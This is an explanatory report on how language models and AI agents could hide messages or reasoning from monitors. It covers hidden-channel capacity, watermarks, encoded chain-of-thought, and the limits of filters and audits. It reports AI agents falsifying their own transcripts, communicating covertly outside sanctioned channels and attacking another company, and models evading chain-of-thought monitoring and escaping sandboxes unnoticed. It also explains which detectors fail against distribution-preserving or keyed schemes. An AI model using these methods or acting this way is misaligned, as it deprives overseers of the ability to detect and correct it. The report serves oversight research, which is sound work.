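A 500-token reply with an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token can hide at most 250 bits, and Rinberg and colleagues note that schemes for language models can come close to this limit. Those 250 bits are enough for a 128-bit cryptographic key, but just short of a 256-bit one. A terabyte of model weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it would take 32 billion such replies, or about 88 years at a million replies a day.

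Rinberg and colleagues estimate a much shorter time: if a provider sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day and nobody checks the output, a terabyte of weights could leave in about one day. Their example assumes that all the traffic is stolen data. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so 32 billion replies amount to 64 terabytes of text. At the same daily volume, a sender who preserved the distribution at 0.5 bits per token would need about 64 days. A model that takes months or years to steal may no longer be worth having, but a stolen key can be sent in one reply.

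Measurements suggest that the assumed figure of 0.5 bits is rather high for a chat model. Some researchers express entropy as a branching factor, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. Half a bit corresponds to a branching factor of about 1.4. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models before and after alignment tuning, the further training that makes a model helpful and safe. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), alignment tuning typically divides the branching factor by two to five, which removes between 1 and 2.3 bits per token. The effect can be larger at the start of a reply, where in one case the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 to 0.26 bits per token.

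The amounts hidden in experiments are a more direct guide. *Semantic Steganography* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that three existing schemes hid between 0.17 and 0.18 bits per token on ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese chat model. One of them, Discop, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged, hid 0.176 bits per token, or about 2.5 bits per sentence. At that rate, a 128-bit key would take about 52 sentences. With a compressed version of the same model, the rates rose to between 0.26 and 0.27 bits per token. Both tests used a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least probable tokens, which reduced entropy.

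| Bits per token | Basis | Bits in 500 tokens | Replies for a 128-bit key | Replies for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Assumption | 250 | 1 | 32 billion |
| 0.263 | Branching factor of 1.2 at the start of a reply | 132 | 1 | 61 billion |
| 0.176 | Discop on ChatGLM2-6B | 88 | 2 | 91 billion |

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues report similar or lower rates for newer models. To test a detector, they built hidden channels on four open models, the largest being Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. The channels hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token when the sender didn't know the sampler's seed, and less than 0.05 when the sender did, because that design sacrificed capacity to make detection harder. Neither kind used every position in the text, so the full capacity may well be higher.

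None of these figures is an average over whole replies from a leading model of late 2026, and extrapolating to such a model is risky. Bai and colleagues suspect that more powerful models have lower entropy. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning and lower temperatures both reduce entropy. Tuning reduced it more in larger models, but the link with size did not hold across model families.

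The amount of text may matter more than the exact rate. At 0.176 hidden bits per token, an agent that wrote 100,000 tokens a day could hide about 2.2 kilobytes a day, roughly a page of plain text.

### Where the guarantee fails in practice

Most of the practical problems prevent the receiver from reading the message but do not help the monitor. For example, the sender's model produces tokens, but the receiver usually gets plain text and has to split it into tokens again. The sender's model might write "cannot" as two tokens, "can" and "not", while the receiver's program reads it as one. The receiver then computes probabilities for a different token sequence than the sender used, and the rest of the message may come out as nonsense.

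Yan and colleagues compare six remedies. Three rule out such errors but change the distribution, which again gives the monitor something to detect. Two keep the distribution but can't rule out every error. Only SyncPool does both, but its capacity drops to zero if it has to work with the model's entire vocabulary.

Differences between computers cause similar trouble. Computers round numbers as they add them, so two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different probabilities. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one comes out. To measure how often this happens, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues took replies with no hidden messages from four open models and replayed them with the same prompts and seeds. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of the tokens came out differently, and between 41% and 87% of the replies contained at least one such token.

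The replay was meant to check servers, but a receiver who recomputes the probabilities on another machine has to cope with the same kind of discrepancy. Not every mismatch would garble a hidden message, and error-correcting codes can help, though they reduce capacity somewhat. Two people with identical laptops and software should have less trouble than people using a hosted model, where the hardware and the mix of jobs can change between requests.

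Text may also change before it reaches the receiver. Bai and colleagues found that receivers could not decode most of the hidden-message texts sent over social networks. They suggest that the platforms converted characters or blocked certain words, or that the receiver split the text into the wrong tokens.

A sender can't make up for low entropy by writing longer replies, because the length of a reply is part of its distribution. An answer of 52 sentences to a yes-or-no question would stand out. To stay undetected, the sender has to spread the message over many replies of normal length and wait for enough occasions to send them.

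The gap between model text and human text is different, because it does help the monitor. Pang (2024), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity*, measures it with relative entropy. Let E be the distribution of human text on some website, M the model's distribution and S the sender's. A perfect scheme makes S identical to M, and so

D(E‖S) = D(E‖M)

Text carrying a hidden message still differs from human writing as much as the model's ordinary output does. Pang tested three schemes on models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and trained classifiers to tell the results from real film reviews on IMDB. The classifiers could detect differences in word frequency between the two. Pang also warns that social networks' automated detectors can block such texts and suspend the accounts that post them. Pang shows that adjusting the model's probabilities towards human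 writing reduces the difference.

An AI agent doesn't have this problem, because everyone expects its messages to come from a model and the honest distribution is M itself.

### Privacy and watermarks

Much of the research on hiding messages in text has a benign purpose. Bai and colleagues want to protect private communication and free speech from surveillance and censorship on social media. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the same methods allow malicious communication, and call for both regulation and research into legitimate uses.

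The practical failures most affect the people with the best reasons to hide something. A dissident who posts on a social network has to sound human, keep the posts short and rely on the platform to deliver them unchanged. Two AI agents that exchange long, openly machine-written messages over a direct connection avoid most of these difficulties. The dissident may also be breaking the model's licence. Yan and colleagues point out that some licences, including those for Meta's Llama models, forbid users to pass off a model's output as human writing.

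Watermarks are the other main legitimate use. A company that runs a model may want to recognise the model's text later, for instance to label it as AI-generated. An undetectable watermark allows this without changing the distribution, so customers get text of the same quality. The sampler derives its random numbers from a secret key instead of drawing fresh ones. To anyone without the key, the numbers look random and the text looks ordinary, but the company can use the key to recompute the numbers and check whether a text fits them.

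Suppose a text contains 100 choices between "warm" and "mild", each equally likely, and the watermarked model uses the key to make every choice. Its text agrees with the key all 100 times. A human writer who has never seen the key agrees with it about 50 times, give or take five. The signal is weaker in real text because predictable words would be the same under any key.

A watermarking method can be adapted to carry hidden messages with little change. Christ, Gunn and Zamir devised an undetectable watermark for language models, and Zamir (2024) extended the method to hide any message the sender chooses in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell whether a text contains a watermark, a hidden message or neither.

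However, watermarks carry much less information than hidden messages. Rinberg and colleagues explain that the detector usually has only a small key, and that designers want the mark to survive changes to the text. Even the schemes with the highest capacity embed about one bit in each block of text, and a block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy. At 0.5 bits per token, a block is 256 tokens long, and at the 0.176 bits per token that Discop achieved on ChatGLM2-6B, it is about 730. Such a watermark can help identify a long article, but a reply of a sentence or two has too little entropy for it to work.

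## Do current AI models hide messages?

People designed and programmed the schemes described so far, but researchers have also tested whether AI models can hide things themselves. Models clearly can when told to, but the tests cover three different abilities, and success at one is weak evidence of the others.

### Three different abilities

Passing a hidden message means getting information to a receiver without a monitor noticing. Reasoning in a form that readers can't follow doesn't require a receiver, because the model produces it for its own use. The best published steganography schemes preserve the text's distribution exactly, so no monitor can detect the hidden message from the text.

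| Ability | What a test measures | What a high score doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a hidden message | How often the receiver recovers the message, and how often one particular monitor notices | That a better monitor would also miss it |
| Reasoning that readers can't follow | How well the model solves problems when its written reasoning is coded, incomplete or absent | That the model can tell another agent anything |
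| Preserving the distribution exactly | How far the probabilities of the texts depart from the honest ones | That a receiver can decode the texts |

A short program can preserve a distribution exactly without understanding the text. A model can hide a message from one monitor but still use some words far too often, which a monitor that counts words would detect.

Small tests also give imprecise estimates of how often a monitor detects hidden messages. Suppose a monitor reads 50 messages from a model, each with hidden content, and flags none. A monitor that catches 5.8% of such messages would miss 50 in a row 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out a detection rate that high. Over hundreds of messages, that rate would be enough to expose the sender, provided the monitor seldom flags texts with nothing hidden in them.

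Most tests also instruct the model to hide something, so they measure its ability to do this but not its tendency to do it unprompted. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025) tests models both with instructions to hide information and in realistic situations where hidden reasoning is likely although nobody asks for it.

### Messages between agents

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues formalized "secret collusion", in which AI agents use hidden communication to conceal the true nature of their interactions from oversight. Researchers still use the concept, but measurements on models from 2024 are a poor guide to those of late 2026. According to *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), that early work showed that language models can hide information in ordinary text when prompted. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski and colleagues,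 2025) then showed that models can do so even if nobody supplies a code. This is harder than following instructions because the sender and receiver have to arrive at the same convention by themselves.

Dineen and colleagues found that some pairs of agents can pass on a confidential fact while a monitor reads every message, though other models mostly fail. Rippin and colleagues found that agents with ordinary software tools can implement published undetectable schemes. The undetectability comes from the program the agent writes, and a human programmer's implementation would have the same guarantee. The result therefore doesn't mean that a model can hide a message in words it chooses itself while exactly preserving their distribution.

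### Fifty pictures

Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026), in *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to hide each of 50 short messages in a picture, without telling it how. They then showed each picture to another copy of Fable, in a new session and with no scheme agreed in advance, and asked whether there was a message and what it was. They also compared Fable with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*, reports that Fable recovered 39 of the 50 messages and Astra 44. The readers didn't see the code that draws the pictures, but they could use Python to analyse the pictures. A gap of five pictures is too small to show that Astra is the better reader.

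In this test, Fable was instructed to pass a message. It invented workable ways of hiding text, and a fresh copy of Fable usually worked them out. But the hiding was not secure. Astra, a model from a different company, received only the picture from Fable, as a monitor would, and read 88% of the messages.

Fable's pictures used no key, so anyone who works out the method can read the message, and reading it proves that it is there. One message was 40 characters long, counting spaces. Letters and spaces can form 27⁴⁰ strings of that length, or about 2¹⁹⁰. English carries perhaps 1.5 bits per character, so only about 2⁶⁰ of those strings are readable. If a simple reading rule produces a random string from an innocent picture, the chance that the string makes sense is about 2⁻¹³⁰. A reader could try a million rules and still almost never find a sentence by accident. A model might report a message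 that isn't there, but anyone can check by applying the model's reading rule to the picture.

Encryption with a shared key removes this proof. In the earlier example with "warm" and "mild", each possible key turns the same words into a different string of bits. If the key is truly random and as long as the message, a stranger who tries every key gets every possible message of that length and has no reason to prefer any of them.

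The pictures may also be statistically distinguishable from ordinary ones, because 23 of the 50 show the same kind of scene. To find out, a monitor could ask Fable for ordinary pictures and count how often this kind of scene appears.

A model can miss a hidden message that it is able to read if nobody asks it to look. The models in the test had instructions to look for hidden text, and Dellinger notes that one user of the social network X needed fairly leading prompts before Fable and Astra found the message in an example picture. Inspectors who do ask can now expect a lot of help from models. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) saved a small picture of a playing card as a plain list of colour values, without its width or height, and told Astra to use no tools except to read the file. Astra guessed the jack of spades, and did so again when they changed the picture to a less obvious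 width. A message hidden without a key is likely to become easier to read with each new model, even in old records that nobody could decode at the time.

### Reasoning that a reader can't follow

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, is among the most useful things an overseer can read. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought can mislead its reader if the model writes in a code, leaves out the revealing parts, or does the reasoning without writing it down. Only writing in a code is steganography, because the other two hide nothing in the text itself.

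*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* describes an attempt to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, to encode its reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain results, and set the rewards to favour encoded reasoning on a simple task. The model learned to encode steps that it needed for its answer, but in most attempts it either never found a workable code or fooled the monitor scoring it in some other way.

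These results became part of *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), which studies training that penalises models for how their reasoning looks. Developers may train this way because of customers' preferences or regulation, but a model could learn to disguise its reasoning and carry on as before. OpenAI has committed to not putting such pressure on the chains of thought of its most advanced models.

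A test that searches for encoded texts can find only a code that the model is already using. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and three co-authors, December 2026) instead looks for signs that a model could reason in code, an ability that would undermine the monitoring of its chain of thought. It looks for these signs in transfer effects, the changes that training on one task causes in another. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) proposes measuring the steganographic gap, which is how much more a text helps a suspected receiver than it helps a comparable reader who lacks the code.

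The evidence on models leaving things out of their chains of thought changed quickly during 2026. In March, Korbak, Carroll, Baker and other researchers at OpenAI judged that models' control over their chains of thought was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. They also warned that poor control doesn't guarantee good monitoring, and announced that OpenAI would report its measure of this control for future frontier models, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

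GPT-6 Astra scored much worse on monitorability. According to OpenAI's documentation, as reported by the technology news site The Stack, Astra can control its chain of thought to make detection less likely if it is instructed to evade monitoring or has information that a monitor is present. Its chains of thought are often shorter and omit or weaken the evidence that a monitor needs. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as expecting that similar declines in future generations would soon leave it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

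AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes a similar trend in the institute's own tests. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they anticipated. According to a Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, but they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

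Leaving something out deprives the monitor of evidence but doesn't send anything to a receiver. Unwritten reasoning matters more for hidden messages, because a model behind a trusted sampler would need it to encrypt anything. AISI measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without written steps, rating difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about six for the best earlier model tested. This shows that models have more room for hidden computation, but not that they can use it to encrypt. A maths problem can be solved in many ways, whereas a cipher requires a long series of exact steps, and one wrong bit early on can ruin the rest.

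AISI also tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, without alerting a monitor that checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT did so in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

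AISI measured the 45% on a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off, and excluded the 64% of all runs in which the model refused to try. If Mythos refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. These escapes involved no hidden messages, but an agent that can judge which actions a monitor will overlook may also be able to judge which text it will overlook.

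OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the causes of these changes. It links better unwritten reasoning to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity, meaning that the underlying model predicts text more accurately. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call both unwritten reasoning and this control imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. If they are right, this will happen even if no developer trains a model to hide anything.

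### Agents that wrote to each other unnoticed

In one well-documented case, AI agents that OpenAI meant to work in isolation communicated with each other during the company's own cybersecurity tests. The independent evaluator METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board over about five days in July. Around 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

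Investigators could read the messages, so the board was a covert channel (a route of communication the designers never intended), not steganography. Even so, the messages went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI confirms in its technical report on the incident that agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company began investigating in early July, after the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reports that OpenAI then stopped the agents from posting, but they soon found another way. The company apparently learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face disclosed it.

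Damage led to both discoveries, although anyone who had looked in the right place could have read the messages. Agents could also use such a board to agree on a scheme and a key, which Rippin and colleagues identify as the barrier. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message.

The incident also gives some evidence about models' tendency to hide things, because the agents tried to conceal what they had done without anyone asking them to. They did extensive research into falsifying their own transcripts, wrongly believing that the program scoring their tests would check those transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. However, tampering with records is a different skill from hiding a message in ordinary text.

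### What finding no cases would prove

Suppose an auditor searches a year of transcripts from a deployed AI system and finds no hidden messages. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to find messages if they were there. Let p be the auditor's estimate, before the search, of the probability that the system contains a hidden channel. Let d be the probability that the search would find the channel if it exists. By Bayes' rule, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

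p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Chance that the search finds a real channel (d) | Probability of a channel before | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |

The last row applies to a distribution-preserving scheme and a search that only reads the text, however many transcripts the auditor reads.

A search is more informative when the hiding method is clumsier. A good reader has a fair chance of finding messages like the ones in Fable's pictures, so a search that found none would lower the 10% a lot. But even for readable messages, d can be lower than it seems. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the communication.

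An unsuccessful search also raises the share of the remaining risk that comes from distribution-preserving channels. Suppose the auditor's initial 10% probability of a hidden channel consists of 9% for clumsy channels and 1% for distribution-preserving ones. Suppose also that the search would find 80% of the clumsy channels and none of the others. After finding nothing, the auditor should put the total at about 3.0%, with 1.9% for clumsy channels and 1.1% for distribution-preserving ones. The overall risk has fallen by more than two thirds, but if there is a channel, the chance that it is distribution-preserving has risen from a tenth to more than a third.

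None of this is a reason to believe that undetectable channels are common. An unsuccessful search barely changes how likely they are, so any estimate has to rest on evidence about ability, motive and opportunity. There is now fairly strong evidence that agents can hide messages when they have tools and are told to, but much weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted.

An auditor can also search beyond the text, checking software, stored files and records of the tools an agent used for an altered sampler, an encoding program or a shared key. If such a search would uncover half of all real channels, finding nothing would lower the auditor's estimated probability that a channel exists from 10% to about 5%, even if the messages were perfectly hidden in the text.

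## What can output filters and message audits establish?

When a search finds nothing, how much that should reassure an auditor depends on what the search examined. A filter inspects messages one at a time for forbidden or unusual content, while an audit compares many messages with those of an approved sender. Both can detect poorly hidden information. But an agent can leak private facts without changing any statistic of its messages, so even an auditor who knows those statistics perfectly may be unable to tell how much the agent is leaking.

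### What each safeguard catches

The simplest filters search for fixed words or patterns. Rinberg and colleagues consider a compromised server that sends out a model's weights as plain numbers. A few rules that flag long runs of digits would easily catch this, but they would miss the same data in another form.

Pattern filters can also catch accidental disclosures. Pandey and colleagues told a small language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to summarise incident records without disclosing certain administrative fields. It still stated at least one of those fields' values in 18.8% of its messages. The researchers found these disclosures by matching whole field values, so a filter with the same list of values could have blocked them.

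Semantic classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, label texts as safe or unsafe. They can catch a disclosure even when its wording is not on any blocklist. However, they assess only a text's overt meaning, so they let through a harmless weather report with a secret hidden in it.

Perplexity tests use a language model to measure how surprising a text is. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise per token, measured in bits. In the earlier weather example, where "sunny" has a probability of 1/2 and "cloudy" and "wet" have 1/4 each, the average is 1.5 bits and the perplexity is about 2.8. If a sender uses the three words equally often, the average surprise rises to (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.67 bits. Over 100 tokens, the sender's text totals about 167 bits, while honest texts total 150, give or take five, so the test would probably detect this sender.

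But a sender who wrote "cloudy" half the time and never wrote "wet" would have the same average surprise as an honest sender. The test would miss the difference because it reduces a distribution to one number. A monitor that counted words would soon detect that "wet" was missing.

A perplexity threshold also has to be calibrated on traffic like the traffic it will monitor. Pandey and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of honest messages in a sample with repeated texts removed, but it flagged 14% of honest messages in the full test stream.

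Trained steganography detectors learn from examples of texts with and without hidden messages. Yan and colleagues review 60 of them. Most of the recent ones build on older pre-trained models such as Google's BERT, and the survey lists only five that can use large language models, but most hiding methods work with new language models as they appear. Detectors are usually tested on film reviews, tweets and news, which have little in common with the messages that AI agents send each other.

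These detectors can work well against methods that edit a finished text or distort a model's probabilities, but they can do no better than chance against methods that preserve the model's distribution, as they did in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*.

A monitor can also compare a sample of messages with a sample from an approved model and test whether both could come from the same distribution. Rinberg and colleagues describe two such tests, which need no access to the model's internals. The tests can reveal that a provider has substituted another model, or that a sender uses some words too often. They can't confirm that any one reply is honest, because they measure similarity over many texts.

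| Safeguard | What it examines | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | Words and characters | Secrets in plain form | The same secrets in another form |
| Classifier of meaning | What the text openly says | Disclosures in unexpected words | Messages hidden in harmless text |
| Perplexity test | Average surprise per token | Gibberish and clumsy word choice | Distortions that leave the average unchanged |
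| Trained detector | Patterns learned from examples | Schemes like those in its training data | Unfamiliar schemes and preserved distributions |
| Comparison with an approved sender | Frequencies over many messages | Statistical shifts, given enough messages and the right test | Preserved distributions |

### Theoretical limits of filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient outside filter can work. Its main theorem concerns a filter that screens prompts before they reach a model. The filter's designers may query the model while building it, but the filter has no access to the model's internals and runs much faster than the model.

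The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computing time. In the best-known version, the solver must square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can use them as a shortcut.

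Under these assumptions, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter can't tell from the innocent ones. The harmful instructions sit inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. If the model and the user share a secret key, the proof only needs to assume that one-way functions exist, which is the standard assumption of modern cryptography. It then covers every filter that runs in feasible time, including filters that run for longer than the model.

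Output filters face a similar limit. For every language model, there is another whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, the measure of harm is part of the construction, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. This result therefore doesn't show that ordinary dangerous text, such as bomb-making instructions, is hard to recognise.

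These are existence results, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe is right if "safe" means a guarantee that holds whatever the model does, because no vendor can prove that a fast filter will work with every model behind it. But a filter that stops most ordinary misuse is still worth having. The main theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but someone would then have to ensure that the filter itself was trustworthy.

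### Two senders that no audit of messages can tell apart

An auditor may want to know whether an agent is leaking private facts, even through harmless messages. In the earlier case of a personal assistant that passes routine tasks to a cloud agent, the auditor reads everything that leaves the user's device. In October 2026, Pandey and colleagues worked out what such an auditor can establish under generous assumptions. They assumed that the auditor knows how common each private record is, how the approved sender would respond to each one, how the receiver acts on each message, and the exact distribution of the messages actually sent. The auditor doesn't know which record lay behind each message.

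In their example, a sender reads incident reports and directs each one to the right team. There are 16 equally likely routes. Each report also contains a private bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is independent of the route. The message consists of the route and one extra bit, which the receiver doesn't need for routing.

The approved sender sets the extra bit by flipping a coin. A leaking sender copies the private bit into it.

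| | Approved sender | Leaking sender |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bit | A coin flip | The private bit |
| Probability of each of the 32 messages | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Incidents routed correctly | All | All |
| Information about the record | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Information about the private bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The 4 and 5 bits are values of the mutual information I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S), where S is the record and Z the message. Both senders use 32 equally likely messages, so H(Z) is 5 bits. H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the message that remains once the record is known. The coin flip makes it 1 bit for the approved sender, and it is zero for the leaking sender. The approved sender therefore reveals 5 − 1 = 4 bits, which identify the route, and the leaking sender reveals 5 − 0 = 5 bits.

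More data wouldn't help the auditor, who already knows the exact distribution. Watching the receiver wouldn't help either, because its actions depend only on the message. The auditor couldn't tell the two senders apart even with the correct route for every incident.

### When an audit does settle the matter

Pandey and colleagues also determine exactly how much such an audit leaves open. Suppose the auditor has confirmed that the messages for each route have the same distribution as the approved sender's. The total leakage can then take any value in the range

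I_R ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ I_R + C_R

I_R is the information that the messages give about the route, and C_R is the most that they could add about the rest of the record without changing any of the confirmed distributions. In the example, I_R is 4 bits and C_R is 1 bit, so the messages could reveal anywhere from 4 to 5 bits in total. If the extra bit matched the private bit three quarters of the time, the messages would reveal about 4.19 bits and still look the same to the auditor.

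C_R must be zero for the audit to establish how much private information leaks. This requires that, for every route, either the route already determines everything private in the record or the approved sender has only one possible message. An agent that writes free-text summaries of private files will rarely meet either condition.

A perfect match with the approved sender also doesn't show that a sender is discreet, because the approved sender may itself leak private information. Pandey and colleagues estimate that their honest Qwen model, which occasionally slipped, leaked up to 0.26 bits of information about a private bit. An audit that used this model as its baseline would treat the same leak from other senders as normal.

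### What private records add

An auditor who can see the true private bit next to each message can better distinguish the two senders, because the leaking sender's extra bit always matches the private bit, while the approved sender's matches it half the time. If the two senders are equally likely at the start, the auditor can identify the right one from a single message with probability 3/4. The probability that the approved sender would match ten times in a row by chance is 1 in 1,024. More generally, trusted records of every private state and the message that followed it let an auditor calculate exactly how much the messages reveal on their own.

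However, a sender and receiver who share a key can escape detection. If the sender combines each private bit with a fresh key bit, as in the earlier example with "warm" and "mild", the auditor's records show no connection between the private bit and the message. According to Pandey and colleagues, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir have constructed hidden conversations that no feasible test can distinguish from honest ones, even if the auditor knows the agents' private contexts.

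Trusted records also reduce privacy, because the auditor has to read the information the audit is meant to protect. A user could reasonably let software on their own device do this, but probably not an outside inspector. Ordinary network logs can't replace these records, because they don't reliably record which private file led to which message.

### What monitors detected in an experiment

Pandey and colleagues tested several monitors on an artificial version of the routing task. They wrote 64 incident records, four for each of the 16 routes, and treated one bit of the administrative fields as private. The same Qwen model wrote the messages. In the main test, a leaking sender made the private bit recoverable from each message but slightly shifted the messages' distribution.

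The private bit was recoverable in all 8,192 test rounds. The messages led to the correct route in 98.60% of rounds, versus 98.90% for the honest sender. That difference could be chance, so an operator who tracked only task performance would have had no reason for suspicion.

The researchers later added a sender designed to preserve the distribution of messages for each route. It made the bit recoverable in 97.72% of rounds and routed incidents as accurately as the honest sender.

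Each monitor's score was its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen leaking message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Monitor | AUC, distribution shifted | AUC, distribution preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Format and length, one message | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Character patterns, one message | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Surprise, one message | 0.496 | 0.495 |
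| Informed monitor, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Informed monitor, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Monitor told the private bit and the code, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The generic monitors missed the leak even when the distribution had shifted, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence that a sender preserves the distribution, let alone that it is honest. The informed monitor used information about how the suspected sender worked to calculate how much more likely each message was to come from that sender than from the honest one. With 16 messages, it usually ranked the leaking sender as more suspicious.

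The score of 0.645 is also close to the best that any monitor could achieve with one message. The total variation distance δ between leaking and honest messages, which caps any monitor's advantage, was about 0.189. On a graph of detection rate against false-alarm rate, every monitor's curve must therefore stay below a line that starts at δ and rises to 1. The AUC is the area under the curve, so it can be at most

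1 − (1 − δ)²/2 = ½ + δ − δ²/2

With δ at 0.189, the limit is 0.671.

Pandey and colleagues analyse the case where the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In that case, the size of the shift is proportional to how much honest messages already depend on the bit. This kind of leak is therefore harder to detect when the approved sender's messages reveal less about the bit. An operator who trains an agent to stop mentioning private details reduces accidental disclosure but also weakens the signal that the informed monitor relies on.

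A high AUC doesn't by itself justify an accusation. At the threshold the researchers chose, the informed monitor flagged 36 of 64 groups of 16 leaking messages and one of 64 honest groups. If 1% of senders leak, only about 27% of flagged groups would come from leaking senders. The false-alarm rate is also imprecise because it is estimated from only 64 honest groups.

The informed monitor had advantages that a real one would probably lack. It scored each message against all 64 possible records, but a real collection of emails or health files has far more possibilities. It also had the model's exact tokens, which a monitor at the edge of a device wouldn't normally see. Against the preserved distribution, its AUC of 0.540 over 16 messages has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.63, which includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task,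 so the exact scores may not carry over to other systems, but the theorem for preserved distributions doesn't depend on the model.

### Auditing a whole conversation

The groups of 16 messages came from separate incidents. In a real conversation, the private fact often stays the same across messages, which can expose a careless sender. Suppose the leaking sender from the 16-route example handles many incidents for one customer, whose private bit never changes, so the extra bit is the same in every message. As with a reused key bit, each message looks normal on its own, but an auditor who compared the messages about that customer would notice the repetition.

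An auditor who checks after every message needs a rule that limits the overall risk of a false alarm, however long the conversation runs. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with a score of 1. After each message, the auditor multiplies the score by the ratio of the message's probability under the suspected sender to its probability under the honest one, given everything sent before. For an honest sender, this ratio is at most 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that an honest sender's score ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%.

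In the customer example, the score stays at 1 after the first message, because both senders are equally likely to start with either bit. Each repetition doubles the score, because the leaking sender always repeats the bit, while the honest one repeats it with probability 1/2. After eight messages the score reaches 128, and the auditor can raise the alarm. The score would stay at 1 for a sender that matched the honest distribution over the whole conversation.

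Pandey and colleagues show that a lasting private fact can leak without changing the statistics of the whole conversation, if the honest messages and the private fact meet certain conditions. Passing the test for repetition therefore doesn't prove that nothing leaked, though the test is good at catching careless leaks.

In the earlier example with texts A and B, two messages could reveal more than twice as much as one without changing the distribution. This is still true if the sender learns the second secret bit only after sending the first message, but the most the two messages can reveal then falls from 1.394 bits to 1.099.

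### Looking for collusion in groups of agents

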